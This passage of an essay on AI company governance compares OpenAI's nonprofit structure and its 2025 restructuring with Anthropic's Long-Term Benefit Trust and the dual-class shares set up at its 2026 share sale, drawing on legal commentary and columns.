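The *Harvard Law Review* chapter presents the same events as an example of what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. Hart and Zingales had public companies in mind, where a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company and plan to make it dirty and more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the matter, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Directors who see this coming make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. The usual remedy is to take power from shareholders, and OpenAI's founders had done so about as thoroughly as anyone could.

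*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's safeguards guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI gave claims on its profits to its employees and Microsoft, who also supplied the labour and computing it needed to operate. The chapter calls these two groups "superstakeholders" because they can shut the company down if they dislike a decision, while an ordinary shareholder can sell or complain. On the org chart, Levine wrote "MONEY" over Microsoft alone, though his Tuesday column treated the staff's equity as nearly as important. The chapter considers the outcome a flaw in the design, whereas Levine saw "a standard and real problem in nonprofit governance" at a very expensive nonprofit.

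Equity gave the staff a reason to want Altman back. The February 2024 sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, against $29 billion a year earlier. That is a rise of 176%, not the nearly 300% given in the chapter. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of share purchases and considering valuing their stakes at zero. But the chapter's account of what happened inside OpenAI is admittedly speculative, and profit doesn't explain everyone's behavior. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal knowing that it could hurt the company's value, and three days later he signed the letter. Some employees may have trusted Altman more than a board that wouldn't explain why it had fired him.

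Employees could frighten the board by threatening to leave because they were very hard to replace and Microsoft would take them all, which would have been just as true if OpenAI had paid them only in cash. This limits what the chapter's proposed repairs could achieve. One is to give staff more shares when the company meets safety goals, though somebody would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear only decades after the shares had vested. Another is to borrow from socially minded lenders on terms that penalise the company for drifting from its mission, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers who would otherwise want equity. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders. Either repair might have made employees care less about the share sale, but they could still have left.

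## How the structure compares with Anthropic's and with OpenAI's after 2025

Some of OpenAI's staff left and started competitors. In the week that Sutskever announced one of them, Safe Superintelligence, Levine joked about OpenAI producing new firms to escape its own commercial pressure. Willison saved the joke in June 2024. The largest of these competitors is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. No column by Levine on Anthropic's structure or its 2026 share sale has surfaced, but his questions about OpenAI apply equally well to Anthropic's documents, although "who controls it?" takes longer to answer.

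### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no charity above it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in order to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. That benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. (In the 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) read, the aim was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".)

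This duty gives directors a lot of freedom. They may put safety before profit, but they don't have to, whereas OpenAI's investors had signed an agreement that put the mission first. Anthropic pointed out a second weakness when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to look after stockholders whatever the charter allows. Anthropic's solution was to create a stockholder with no interest in money. Its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain how it works:

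1. Anthropic issued special Class T shares to the trust. They carry the right to elect directors and almost no claim on profits.
2. Five trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic vote those shares. The company chose the first five. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the company.
3. The trustees at first elected one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.
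4. The trustees get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information, though the company may withhold some of it.
5. The trustees and stockholders can agree to change the arrangement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change it without the trustees, and the majority they need grows over time.

The trust is supposed to restrain Anthropic and its stockholders, but they also have the clearest right to enforce it. The company can go to court to do so, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers mention no such right for the public, and no attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, because it isn't one.

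Critics have mostly objected to the supermajority. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. In an October 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the company's charter. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. That matters because a trust that 70% of stockholders could abolish would be much weaker than one that took 95% to abolish.

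The defence of letting investors end Anthropic's trust is that nobody had tried this before. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way out if it went wrong. A legal paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June argues that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's, mainly because investors can end the trust. Critics object most to that same clause. They are right about the secrecy, but the paper has a point too, because OpenAI's investors had no such way out in November 2023.

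### The founders' share

Anthropic added a second centre of power when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, went through the five classes of stock:

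| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of directors | No |
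| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

A chart of Anthropic like Levine's would have "MONEY" over Classes A and N and "controls" over Classes F and T. Class N gives Amazon and Google a claim on profits without a vote, which is roughly what Microsoft had at OpenAI. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, so they have some of the leverage that Microsoft had.

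The founders' share is hard to remove. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. (Each has pledged to give away 80%.) If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

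Anthropic's board now has seven seats. The trust fills four and the founders' votes decide the other three, one of which belonged to investors before the share sale. In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left it without a majority, with three directors on each side. loops noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff got by threatening to resign. These rules make a repeat of November 2023 less likely, but only because the trustees would have trouble winning a fight with the founders.

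Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

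*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he hadn't seen an explicit rule sending decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board. He called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees.

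Anthropic's structure didn't seem to deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the duty to humanity might lead some of them to discount the stock. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026) called it the largest share offering in history. Investors might have paid even more for shares with real votes.

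### "A bit more normal"

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, came to a similar legal form. Its first restructuring proposal would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants, with little control over the business, according to Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed. The Not For Private Gain campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. They worried about losing the contractual duty to the mission, and they also objected to the charity giving up control at all.

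The attorneys general had much more leverage than in November 2023, because OpenAI needed them not to object and the restructuring would take longer than a weekend. After OpenAI talked with both offices, Altman announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control and investors would get ordinary stock. Levine's headline the next day, that OpenAI would get "a bit more normal", was about right. The plan kept two of the three parts of his "dumb simple model", the controlling nonprofit and the company that builds and sells the models, and would replace the third, the complicated set of claims on profits.

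OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in a new public benefit corporation that doesn't cap shareholders' profits. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, as Stokel-Walker describes it, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and a safety committee on the nonprofit side can halt the release of a model even if it passes the company's own safety tests. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a release.

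Aprill thinks this is much better than the earlier proposal, but she questions how independent the foundation is. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some effort to address this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Ordinarily, however, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule him.

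### Four points of comparison

| | OpenAI before October 2025 | OpenAI since then | Anthropic since its share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board? | The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors | The foundation | The trust (four seats) and, in effect, the founders (three) |
| What must directors put first? | The charity's mission | A balance of interests, but only the mission on safety and security | A balance of interests |
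| Who gets very large profits? | The nonprofit, once everyone else reached their caps | All shareholders, including the foundation | Holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| Who can undo the arrangement? | The nonprofit's board, subject to the attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The trustees with stockholders, or a supermajority without the trustees |

The biggest change at OpenAI is in who gets very large profits. On Schizer's figures, the nonprofit was due about $6 billion of the first $275 billion and everything after that. A 26% shareholder gets 26% of every dollar that the company pays out. If the old caps had stayed fixed, the two deals would be worth the same to the nonprofit at about $363 billion of total profits:

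| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | at most $6 billion | $52 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

So the foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but far worse off if it becomes the kind of company its founders talked about in 2019. The annual increases in the caps would have raised the break-even point, which helps OpenAI's case, though new share issues could shrink the foundation's 26% stake and weaken that case. The foundation also received a warrant for extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, so in the most extreme cases it would recover some of what it gave up. Mowshowitz's complaint about theft is strongest in those cases, which are also the ones the caps were meant for.

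Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. It has put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, and Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares. If all seven founders keep their pledges, they will give away roughly another 8% of the company. The total, about 13%, is half of the OpenAI foundation's stake, and most of it depends on the founders' personal pledges.

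Musk's failed lawsuit left OpenAI's new structure in place. The company's need for money is a more likely threat to it. One commentator told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. He said Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."
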